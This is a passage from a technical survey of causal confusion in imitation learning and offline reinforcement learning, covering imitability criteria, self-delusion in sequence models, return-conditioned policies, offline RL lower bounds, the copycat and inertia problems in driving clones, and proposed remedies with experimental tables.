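Substituting the second equation into the third gives $Y = 1$, so the driver always earns the reward. But $X$ also equals $U\oplus 1$, which is independent of $Z$, so in the films the driver seems to act at random whatever the positions of the cars. A clone that reproduces the frequencies of the driver's actions perfectly earns the reward half the time, and so does every other policy that uses only $Z$. The remedy is to add the tail light to the recorded data as a new variable.

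A learner can sometimes match the expert even when its data is missing a column. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if some policy, computed from the recorded distribution, earns the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every model that fits the causal diagram. In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. The test for imitability deletes the arrows that leave the action, so any remaining connection between the action and the reward runs through whatever prompted the action. If some set of variables available to the learner blocks all these connections, the set meets the "π-backdoor" criterion, and the learner can match the expert by copying how the expert's actions depend on that set. If no such set exists, the performance is not imitable.

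In the motorway example, the tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward, and the learner can't block this connection. If the light affected the driver but not the reward, the learner could ignore it and do equally well. The criterion is necessary only for someone who knows nothing beyond the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that the recorded frequencies sometimes make imitation possible even when the diagram alone does not.

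With several decisions, checking each action separately is not enough. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, construct a case with two hidden coin tosses, $U_1$ and $U_2$. The expert's first action is $X_1 = U_1$. The expert then sees $Z = U_1\oplus U_2$ and chooses $X_2 = Z$, and the reward is $Y = X_1\oplus X_2\oplus U_2\oplus 1$. For the expert, each toss appears twice and cancels, so $Y$ is always 1. The learner can't see $U_1$, so it can't choose a first action that cancels it, and $Z$ alone gives no information about $U_2$. The learner earns 0.5 on average whatever it does, even though the problem passes an older test called the sequential backdoor.

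Kumor and colleagues' own test, the sequential π-backdoor, works backwards from the last action. It checks each action in a diagram where the later actions already follow the learner's rules. An action can fail its check without failing the whole test if the later actions make it irrelevant to the reward. Kumor and colleagues prove that passing the test is necessary and sufficient for imitation from the diagram. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples showing that neither the older condition nor this one for imitation implies the other.

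An exact check is impractical over a thousand steps because the diagram has thousands of nodes and the sets of variables grow with time. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) run the check on a short diagram of $k+1$ steps and apply the answer to a sliding window of the last $k$ steps. They prove this is correct if the causal structure is the same at every step and no influence, including hidden confounding, reaches back more than $k$ steps.

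They tested the method on simulated robots in mazes. In one set of tasks, a four-legged "ant" has a compass but can't observe its own orientation, and a hidden wind disturbs both the compass and the robot's movement. The compass affects nothing else. It is a collider, a variable that two others influence, in this case orientation and wind. Using a collider as an input makes its causes correlated. If the needle points north-east and the robot faces north, wind is a likely explanation. A clone that uses the compass therefore picks up correlations that depend on the wind in the recordings. In the other tasks, a humanoid robot has a vibration sensor that hidden tremors disturb. The table gives the percentage of successful runs after the distribution of wind or tremors changed.

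| Task | Expert | Cloning with the sensor | Cloning without it | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The last two columns show new methods that leave out the sensor and also learn from their own attempts in the simulator, so they use more than recorded behaviour. Errors still accumulated when cloning used the right inputs. Cloning without the sensor achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze, 71% in the large one and 31% in the medium humanoid maze, where successful runs take longest. The large humanoid maze is too hard to show which method is better, since even the expert rarely succeeds there and several standard errors exceed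 two points.

During training, with the expert's wind or tremors, the methods that used the sensor scored about as well as those that didn't, and sometimes better. Tagor and colleagues conclude that tests under the training conditions can't reveal this kind of confounding. Their method needs someone to supply the causal diagram, which they knew in these experiments because they had built the environments.

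### A model that treats its own actions as evidence

Sometimes the data are adequate for acting, but the model uses them wrongly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Developers often train such a model on records of an expert's actions and observations, then let it act by sampling each action from its predictions.

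Ortega and colleagues give an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on many such episodes, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it doesn't know which box is right, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, though the true probability is one half. The researchers call this a delusion. More episodes would not correct it, because they would only confirm that the expert opens the right box.

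In the notation of interventions, the model computes $P(\text{prize}\mid a)$ when it should compute $P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))$. An expert's action is evidence about what the expert knew, but the model's own action is not. After acting, the model should therefore update only on what happened next, leaving out the probability that the expert would have chosen that action.

Suppose the game has many rounds, the prize stays put, and the expert opens the right box 90% of the time. Instead of showing what is inside, an opened box beeps with probability 0.7 if it holds the prize and 0.3 if it holds the frog. The model opens box 1 at random and hears nothing, which is evidence for the frog. The correct probability that box 1 holds the prize is now 0.3. A model that counts its own choice as an expert's arrives at

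$$\frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3 + 0.1\times 0.7} \approx 0.79.$$

The learner will probably open box 1 again, and each time it does, it becomes more confident that the prize is there, whether or not the box beeps. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant with a similar fault. It keeps returning to its earlier answer that cheeseburgers are available, even though a customer repeatedly corrects it about the menu.

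A delusion requires a hidden variable that the expert knew about, unlike the copycat problem, in which a clone repeats its last action because experts usually repeat theirs. If the model's observations reveal the hidden variable, its own actions add no false evidence. Otherwise, it has to treat its past actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues show that this amounts to drawing a guess about the hidden variable from the model's current beliefs and acting as the expert would if the guess were true. Under broad conditions, this policy converges to the expert's. The learner can discover the hidden variable in the boxes example by acting, whereas the drone films lack information that it needs and can never obtain. But the learner must know which variables cause which, and it can't work that out from the recorded frequencies alone.

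### Mistaking luck for skill

A similar error affects a simple approach to offline reinforcement learning. *RvS* (2021) brings together several methods that use only supervised learning to train a policy to predict the logged action from the state and some later outcome, such as the average reward over the rest of the episode. To get good behaviour, one then gives the trained policy a high return as input, and it predicts the actions that go with that return.

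By Bayes' rule, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, a policy that has learned the log perfectly chooses action $a$ in state $x$ with probability

$$\beta_R(a\mid x) = \frac{f(R\mid x,a)}{f(R\mid x)}\,\beta(a\mid x).$$

Here $\beta(a\mid x)$ is how often people in the log took the action, and $f$ gives the probability (or density) of the return $R$. The formula gives more weight to actions that often preceded $R$, whatever their other results were.

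*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a game that has one safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, and two gambles that can win or lose. A smaller version with one gamble shows the same problem. Suppose the gamble gives 5 with probability 0.2, 1 with probability 0.2, and −5 with probability 0.6, for an average of −1.8. Suppose also that the people in the log chose each action half the time.

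Every episode with a return of 5 came from the gamble, so a policy asked for a return of 5 always gambles and loses 1.8 on average. Asking for a return of 1 does better, but the gamble produced one sixth of the episodes with that return, so the policy gambles one time in six and averages $\tfrac{5}{6}\times 1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\times 1.8 \approx 0.53$. Always choosing the safe action would earn 1, but no target return makes the policy do that. These figures already assume an unlimited number of episodes. A larger log only brings the learned frequency of gambling closer to one for a target of 5 and to one sixth for a target of 1.

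A different log would change one of these results. If people had chosen the safe action 90% of the time, a policy asked for a return of 1 would gamble only about 2% of the time, but a policy asked for 5 would still always gamble.

Paster and colleagues also use the board game Connect Four, with an opponent who plays perfectly except for a small chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The learner can win for certain by playing well to the end, or it can stack that column and win quickly if the opponent fails to block it. A policy trained to reproduce the quickest wins would learn to stack the column. Ortega and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as another delusion, in which the policy conditions on a return it has chosen for itself and so acts as if it had evidence that it will be lucky.

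*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, is about when the method is safe. The clearest case is a deterministic environment, where the same actions always lead to the same return. A high return in the log then shows that the actions leading to it work.

### Good coverage and a good model can still be insufficient

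Methods that estimate average returns avoid this mistake. In the small gamble, they would compare 1 with −1.8 and choose the safe action. They usually estimate $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. Ideally, such a method would succeed with a reasonable amount of data whenever the log has good coverage and the learner's family of models includes the true value function.

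In supervised learning, if the right answer is a linear function of $d$ features and the data vary well in every direction of the feature space, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with $d$, and the fitted model is accurate on any test distribution. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that analogous conditions are not enough for decisions. They assume that the value function of every policy is linear in the features and that the log covers the features as evenly as possible. Even so, in some problems with $T$ steps, any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^T$ samples to estimate a policy's value, which is ten billion for 200 features and five steps.

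The cause is that errors multiply from step to step. Suppose the log covers $m$ basic states at each step, each with its own feature, and all of them lead to one further state that never appears in the log. This missing state's features are the sum of the basic states' features divided by $\sqrt m$, so by linearity its value is the sum of their values divided by $\sqrt m$. If the estimate for every basic state is too high by $\delta$, the estimate for the missing state is too high by $m\delta/\sqrt m = \sqrt m\,\delta$. The basic states one step earlier all lead to this missing state, so their estimates have the same error, which grows by another factor of $\sqrt m$ at the next missing state. With $m = 100$, the error grows tenfold per step and 100,000-fold over five. To keep the error after five steps to about 1, the learner has to estimate the final values to within about 0.00001, which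 takes about ten billion samples if the rewards are noisy.

The log in this argument covers every feature but not every state. Wang and colleagues note that the difficulty disappears if the log's distribution is close to that of the policy being evaluated, or if the features meet a stronger condition: working back one step from any linear value function gives another linear function. Their theorem assumes neither condition.

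Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, rules out noise as an explanation. The algorithm he considers observes the exact rewards and transition probabilities at the points in its dataset, and it gets the best data distribution that anyone could choose in advance for the class of problems. With a linear value function, it may still need exponentially many points, both to evaluate a policy and to find a good one. This is because, unlike a learner that interacts with its environment, it cannot use earlier results to decide what to collect next.

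The difficulty does not depend on having many features either. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that the gap between offline and interactive learning can be arbitrarily large even when the number of features is constant. They conclude that efficient offline learning requires either restrictive coverage conditions or a stronger assumption about the models than supervised learning needs.

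All three results concern worst cases, and an ordinary log may be far easier to learn from. The difficulty they describe also differs from the problem with the drone films, which no amount of data would solve. In Wang and colleagues' construction, the standard least-squares estimate is correct on average and improves with more data, but the amount required is too large to collect.

### What a shorter horizon can hide

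Because long horizons cause so much trouble, practitioners often shorten them by training on clips of a few steps or counting only the rewards within a limited time. In experiments, shorter horizons have helped offline methods use larger logs. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, January 2026) showed that shortening the horizon can also discard the information needed to find the best policy.

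In their simplest example, the agent makes one real choice, to go left or right at the start. Either way, it then passes through the same sequence of situations, and at the end it receives a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. The learner trains on clips that begin after the choice and stop before the reward. These clips are all identical, so no algorithm that relies on them can tell left from right, even with infinitely many clips.

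This proof depends on where the clips begin and what they record. Suppose a driver decides whether to refuel before a long journey, and the training clips come from the middle. If the images include the fuel gauge, clips of journeys with and without refuelling differ. A method that learns each state's value from that of the next could then work back from an empty tank to the decision at the start, provided that the clips together cover the whole journey. Such a method needs only single steps when each state records everything relevant to the future. Nidadala and Guthi therefore assume that the clips omit the first action and that it cannot be inferred from the recorded states. In a variation on the example, the two routes pass through different states, but the learner's representation merges those states.

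In another of their examples, the learner has full information about the state. At each of $H+1$ steps, the agent can take a reward of 1 or decline it. If it ever takes one, it receives a penalty $M$ at the end, after the shortened horizon. With ten steps and a penalty of 100, a learner that counts only the ten steps estimates a total of 10 from taking every reward. The true total is −90, while an agent that always declines ends with 0. More episodes would make the estimate of 10 more precise, but the learner can't prefer declining unless it counts the final penalty.

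## Imitation experiments that add misleading information

The proofs so far show that a cloned policy can fail no matter how many recordings it learns from, but not how often this happens in practice. A direct way to investigate is to take a task that cloning handles well, give the learner an extra variable that predicts the expert's action without causing it, and see what changes. De Haan and colleagues, who introduced the brake-light example, ran such experiments in 2019.

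### The previous action as an extra input

The researchers used five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded its behaviour and trained clones on the recordings.

One clone, labelled "confounded", received the expert's previous action along with the current observation. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was one more number in the list of inputs. In the Atari games, it was a small digit in the corner of the screen. A second clone, labelled "original", had the same network design and demonstrations but did not receive the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, it received random noise instead, so both clones had the same number of inputs and a longer input could not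 explain a difference between them. In the Atari games, the original clone saw the screen without a digit, though a random digit would have made a closer comparison.

De Haan and colleagues plotted reward against the number of training examples for MountainCar, Hopper and Pong. With more examples, the original clone's reward approached the expert's. The confounded clone needed far more examples to do as well, or never did with any number they tried. Yet all the clones predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings with almost no error. In Pong, the confounded clone had a lower held-out loss than the original but scored worse in play.

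These results resemble two of the cases from the gauge example. Where the confounded clone catches up, the real causes probably predict at least as well as the previous action, and the learner only needs more examples to find them. In Pong, however, the lower held-out loss suggests that the digit gave the network information it had not extracted from the rest of the screen. More recordings would then reduce its reliance on the digit only if the network learned from them to read the screen better.

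De Haan and colleagues also checked whether an analysis of the recordings could identify the misleading variable. In MountainCar, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the misleading variable, the previous action, carried 0.654 bits, so the strength of the association does not distinguish it from the real causes. The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, instead tests whether a variable still carries information about the action once the past is known. All three figures then fell below 0.03 bits, which would imply that nothing the expert sees causes its actions. They fell because the simulation is deterministic, so the car's previous state and the previous action together fix its current state, and the real causes add no further information.

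### Choosing among causal graphs

Their remedy therefore adds a small amount of new evidence to the recordings. A causal graph in this setting only has to specify which of the $n$ inputs influence the expert, so a string $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones is enough to describe it. There are $2^n$ such strings. Instead of training a separate network for each, de Haan and colleagues trained a single one:

$$\hat A = f_\phi(X\odot G,\; G).$$

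The product $X\odot G$ sets every input that $G$ excludes to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish an input that happens to be zero from one that the graph excludes. During training, the algorithm draws graphs at random and adjusts the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs. After training, fixing $G$ gives the policy for that graph. In the car example, different settings of $G$ give a policy that depends only on the road and one that depends only on the brake light.

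The algorithm must then find out which policy works. If an expert is available, the algorithm runs a mixture of the policies, collects the situations they encounter and picks those in which the policies disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is in the road but the brake light is off. The expert labels these situations, and the algorithm scores each graph by how well its policy predicts the labels. Unlike DAgger, which retrains the policy on such labels, this method only has to choose among policies it already has.

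Without an expert, the algorithm runs one policy per episode and records the total reward. This requires an environment where bad policies can't do serious harm.

Either way, testing every graph would take too long, so the algorithm fits a linear model with one weight per input. Suppose the policy that uses only the pedestrian scores 10, the one that uses both the pedestrian and the light scores 4, and the other two score 1 each. Policies that use the pedestrian score 6 more on average than those that don't, and policies that use the light score 3 less on average than those that don't. The algorithm would keep the pedestrian and drop the light.

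A linear model can weight inputs wrongly when one partly substitutes for another. If the policy with both inputs earned 8 and the one with only the light earned 6, the light would have a weight of +1.5, even though the best policy doesn't use it. The algorithm reduces this risk by drawing more often from the graphs that its current weights favour. Once most of the policies it tries include the pedestrian, their scores should reveal the harm done by the light.

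When de Haan and colleagues used reward to choose the graph, the method found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. They compared this with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy in the environment until its behaviour resembles the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to match the result on Hopper, but the extra variable made no significant difference to its training. In Pong and UpNDown, the graph method matched a clone trained without the digit, and in Enduro it improved on the confounded clone.

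Expert queries worked less well. They closed part of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. They were ineffective in the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

The method also needs inputs that separate the causes from everything else. A pixel is not a cause in this sense, so for the Atari games the researchers first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Compression alone lowered the scores somewhat. To test whether separation matters, they applied a fixed random rotation to the three inputs of MountainCar, so that each new input combined all three original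 ones. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they chose the graph by reward, and from −140 to −165 when they used expert queries.

The number of graphs grows quickly, from 8 in MountainCar to over a billion with 30 inputs. This makes training difficult more than the search, which fits only one weight per input. With 30 inputs, the network almost never trains on the same graph twice, so its policy for any particular graph depends on how well it generalises from the others. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) write in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that the algorithm's complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables, which would make it too computationally demanding for driving, but this overstates how much computation the search needs.

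### The copycat problem

In ordinary driving data, a short history of the car's movements carries much the same information as a digit showing the previous action would. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2019 driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in the video game GTA V. Both networks received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's past positions.

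| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the recorded actions. The network with history predicted them better but drove worse on all three measures. The collision counts varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55, so they would be weak evidence on their own. The table also doesn't show which information from the history the network used.

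In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) propose that in many such cases the network recovers the expert's previous action and repeats it. They call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's actions change rarely and the last one can be recovered from the history. Suppose a car waits at a red light for ten seconds and then drives for ten, recorded at ten images per second. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only one of the 200 images, the one where the light turns green, but if it controlled the car, the car would never start moving.

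Unlimited recordings can lead to the same policy if the network has an imperfect view of the light. Suppose the light changes with probability 0.01 at each step and the expert always obeys it. The clone knows the expert's previous action and has a reading of the light that is wrong 5% of the time. If the car is waiting and the reading is green, the odds that the light has really changed are

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.95}{0.99\times 0.05}\approx 0.19,$$

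which is a probability of about 16%. The best prediction is that the car will go on waiting. Always repeating the previous action is wrong on 1% of the recorded steps, while following the reading is wrong on 5%, so a learner that minimises its error will ignore the light. If the reading were wrong less than 1% of the time, the best prediction would follow the light instead. More data can thus cure this copycat only by improving the network's view of the light.

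Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated robots. They gave the clones the joint positions at the current and previous moments, but not the velocities. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. If the clones were copying, their actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's. The clones' actions were much easier to predict. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The robots whose clones were most predictable relative to the expert also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. This correlation does not prove that copying caused the failures, since a robot that has stopped moving for another reason is also predictable. But the clones' behaviour is consistent with copying. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and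 some clones of the "half-cheetah" never started to move.

History still did more good than harm in these experiments. Clones that received the previous positions as well as the current ones earned more reward in five of the six tasks, because a single set of positions doesn't show how fast the robot is moving. De Haan and colleagues call worse performance with more information a "give-away symptom" of causal confusion, but a clone can evidently have the copycat problem without this symptom if the history helps more than it misleads.

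### More hours of driving, more standing still

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a version of the copycat problem that made a larger share of trips fail as the hours of training data increased. They recorded 100 hours of driving by an automated expert in the simulator CARLA and trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours. Each network received a camera image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next step, so a speed of zero predicts that the driver will not accelerate. Some of the trained cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and never started again. The researchers call this the inertia problem and attribute it to causal confusion.

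All the recordings came from one town in four kinds of weather. The next table compares networks trained on 10 and 100 hours of recordings. Its figures are percentages of test trips.

| Town and weather | Traffic | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Out of time, 10 h | Out of time, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as in training | None | 97.3 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Both as in training | Regular | 83.3 | 87.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
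| New town only | None | 66.0 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Both new | None | 90.7 | 55.3 | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| Both new | Regular | 56.7 | 42.7 | 6.0 | 28.0 |

The large losses occurred only where both the town and the weather were new. In the training town, the extra 90 hours made little difference to success and reduced the share of traffic lights the network crossed on red from 47% to 27%. The results are also uneven, since the network trained on 10 hours did better in the new town under new weather than under familiar weather. Some of the differences may be due to chance in training. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times with different random seeds and estimated the variation in success at 4% on empty roads and 38% in dense traffic. The drop from 90.7% to 55.3% on empty roads is much larger than the 4% variation there.

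The theory in the earlier sections explains why more data didn't remove the problem. Each stop contains many images of a waiting car and only one moment of setting off, and ten times as many recordings from the same town leave that proportion unchanged. The theory doesn't explain why the problem grew worse. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the variety of the data grew too slowly compared with the number of examples of the most common behaviour. Training on the larger dataset may therefore have fitted the network more closely to one town.

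They reduced the problem by training the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose the controls. This encouraged it to use visual signs of motion instead of relying on the speed reading. With 10 hours of data, the change raised the success rate on empty roads in the new town and new weather from 66% to 90%. In regular traffic, the rate rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still failed to restart.

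### Remedies that use only recordings

Speed prediction is one of several remedies that need neither an expert to query nor an environment to practise in. These remedies use knowledge of which variables are likely to mislead. Wen and colleagues suspect the previous action, so they train the network to discard it.

Their network has an encoder, which turns the history into a list of features $e_t$, and a decoder, which predicts the expert's action $a_t$ from those features. A third network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features, and the encoder is trained to make that difficult. Wen and colleagues also give the adversary the correct next action $a_t$. Hiding what $a_t$ already reveals about $a_{t-1}$ then doesn't make the adversary's prediction any worse, so the encoder removes only the rest. If the adversary didn't have $a_t$, the encoder would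 have to throw away much of what predicts the next action, because it is usually similar to the previous one. A further penalty discourages the encoder from passing on more information than the decoder needs.

The table gives the average reward per episode in their six tasks. The Humanoid result for DAgger used 100,000 queries instead of 100.

| Task | Current positions only | With previous positions | With previous positions and the remedy | DAgger, 100 queries | Expert |
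|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2090 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1080 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 978 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 688 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −52 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 701 | 2428 |

The remedy improved on ordinary cloning in every task and came close to the expert in two. With 1,000 queries, DAgger did much better in some tasks, reaching 2170 in Walker2d. De Haan and colleagues' graph method did poorly in the four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run it, probably because it failed to separate the inputs.

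Held-out error was also a poor predictor of performance on Hopper. The ordinary clone with history had a squared error of 0.00089 on the expert's next action and scored 293. A version of the remedy that used only the adversary had more than ten times the error, 0.00948, but scored 683. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not yet improve results significantly when the inputs were images.

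*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, a method for images that doesn't require anyone to identify which feature might be misleading. An autoencoder assigns each patch of the image one of 512 codes, and patches that show similar objects tend to get the same code. During cloning, the algorithm repeatedly picks about half the codes at random and hides every patch that has them. If the digit for the previous action is hidden in half the training steps, the policy has to learn to act without it.

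The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the mean score rose from 73.2% for ordinary cloning to 105.6% for OREO, but the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain. OREO also beat the other methods in games without the printed action, which the researchers take as evidence that causal confusion arises there naturally. They support this with a separate experiment, in which clones that learned Pong with the score visible did badly once it was hidden, while clones that learned without it could play either way. Still, hiding parts of the input is a general way to prevent overfitting, and we can't tell from the Atari scores how much of the improvement comes from reduced confusion.

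Samsami and colleagues use statistical tests to look for causes in driving recordings. They compress each scene into 128 variables and keep a variable only if its past values improve predictions of the car's speed, a criterion known as Granger causality. Two variables met this criterion. A driving policy that used them reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. They measured both because a policy can avoid standing still by accelerating more, but then it crashes more often. The criterion identifies causes only if the data contain everything that influences the speed. The brake-pressure gauge from the earlier example could pass such a test whenever it carries information about something missing from the recordings.

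### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that such policies fail but reject the causal diagnosis. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, but Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing relevant was hidden in those experiments. If the learner sees everything the expert responds to, then

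$$P(a_t\mid do(s_t)) = P(a_t\mid s_t).$$

In other words, the expert reacts to a situation the same way whether it arose naturally or somebody arranged it. A clone that has learned the right-hand side for every situation must therefore also be right about the left-hand side. Cloning would succeed with unlimited data covering all situations and a network that can represent the expert's policy.

On this view, the failures come from too little data or too limited a network, and feedback makes them worse. Suppose each stop in the driving recordings lasts five seconds, or 50 images. A clone that relies on the brake light is wrong only on the first image of each stop, which is 2% of the images of stops. But on the road, when the clone fails to brake, the light stays off, so it makes the same mistake again. Spencer and colleagues call this covariate shift because the right response to each situation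 does not change.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's policy, and the right response is to collect as much data as possible. In the hard regime, the network cannot represent that policy, and the clone also reaches situations that the expert never visits, so somebody has to query the expert. In the "Goldilocks" regime between them, the network is still too limited, but the expert occasionally visits every situation the clone will reach. If the clone meets no situation more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, its excess cost over $T$ steps is at most $TCu\epsilon$. As in the bound for DAgger, $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost, but here $\epsilon$ is measured on the expert's trips. To remove the factor $C$, they propose running the clone in a simulator,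 finding out which situations it meets more often than the expert did, and giving the matching recordings more weight.

As evidence, they repeated common benchmarks with longer training and different networks, and ordinary cloning performed well. They also compared clones with and without the previous action as an input, using 25 demonstrations per task.

| Task | Expert | Without the previous action | With the previous action |
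|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 | 4388 | 4338 |
| Walker2d | 5496 | 5349 | 4451 |
| Ant | 4186 | 3353 | 2919 |

Including the previous action did no harm in MountainCar, although de Haan and colleagues had found clear harm there. This supports the claim that the earlier failure came from limited data or training. The reward fell by 17% in Walker2d and by 13% in Ant, but results varied so much between runs that these differences are uncertain. The table includes no Atari games, so it doesn't explain the Pong result.

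Spencer and colleagues also reinterpret Wen and colleagues' results. They point out that the remedy without its adversary, which amounts to cloning with a better network, already performs about as well as DAgger in many of the tasks. This holds for Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d when DAgger is given 100 queries. In Hopper, though, that version scored 473, less than half the score of either DAgger or the full remedy.

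Both sides agree that confounding is real when the expert responds to something the learner cannot observe. Spencer and colleagues concede that performance will then be poor even with unlimited data. Examples are the driver who reacts to sirens and the clone with the unreliable reading of the traffic light. One can describe that clone's problem as a hidden variable or as a policy that the network can't represent. Codevilla and colleagues' results also lie outside the easy regime, because recordings from one town do not cover the situations in another.

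The disagreement is about what happens when the learner can observe everything the expert uses. An experiment could settle this by training clones on the same task under four conditions: with or without one of the expert's inputs, and with either the previous action or random noise as an extra variable. The experimenters would disturb the expert's driving during the recordings, so that the data included the situations a clone's mistakes lead to. They would then increase the number of demonstrations and the network's size together. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the harm from the previous action will disappear when the learner has all the expert's inputs and persist when one is missing. If it persists in both cases, a shortage of data or network capacity cannot explain it.

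None of the experiments above combines these comparisons. De Haan and colleagues varied the amount of data but not what the learner could observe, and Spencer and colleagues reported the effect of the previous action at only one dataset size. All of this work dates from 2019 to 2021 and used networks that are small by 2026 standards, so it doesn't show whether current robot policies still have the problem. Running the four conditions on a current policy would also test that.

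## Experiments in which more data reduced the confusion

Yue, Salia and colleagues describe a much larger experiment in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (January 2026). They trained policies of up to 1.2 billion parameters on thousands of hours of people playing video games. They report that bigger models and bigger datasets both made the policies depend more on what was on the screen, and they suggest that scaling up may be a practical way to deal with causal confusion, provided that the data become more diverse as well as more plentiful.

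### The brake light in miniature

Before turning to the games, Yue and colleagues built a toy version of the brake-light problem. At each step, a network decides whether to brake based on five inputs: whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on at the previous step (the brake light), and three random numbers. All the training data come from an expert that brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles last for several steps, so the light is usually on when the expert brakes.

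To measure what a network has learned, they compare two situations that separate the obstacle from the light. In $s_o$ there is an obstacle and the light is off, and in $s_b$ the light is on and there is no obstacle. The score is

$$c = \log p(\text{brake}\mid s_o) - \log p(\text{brake}\mid s_b).$$

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in $s_o$ and 0.01 in $s_b$ scores about 4.5. A perfect policy never brakes in $s_b$, so its score is infinite.

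Every network with at least one non-linear layer came close to the causal policy, and deeper networks did so faster. A linear network did not improve, even though a linear rule that uses only the obstacle would be perfect.

This toy problem is a case where the cause fits the data better than the misleading feature. Suppose each obstacle lasts ten steps and is followed by ten clear ones. A policy that copies the light is wrong on the first step of each obstacle and the first step after it, which is 10% of the recorded steps. The causal policy is never wrong, so it has the lowest possible training error, and more data should help.

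We can work out how fast it should help in the linear case. Code the obstacle and the light as $+1$ or $-1$, give them weights $w_o$ and $w_b$, and leave out the random inputs. With the usual log loss, the average training loss is

$$0.9\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(w_o+w_b)}\big) + 0.1\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(w_o-w_b)}\big),$$

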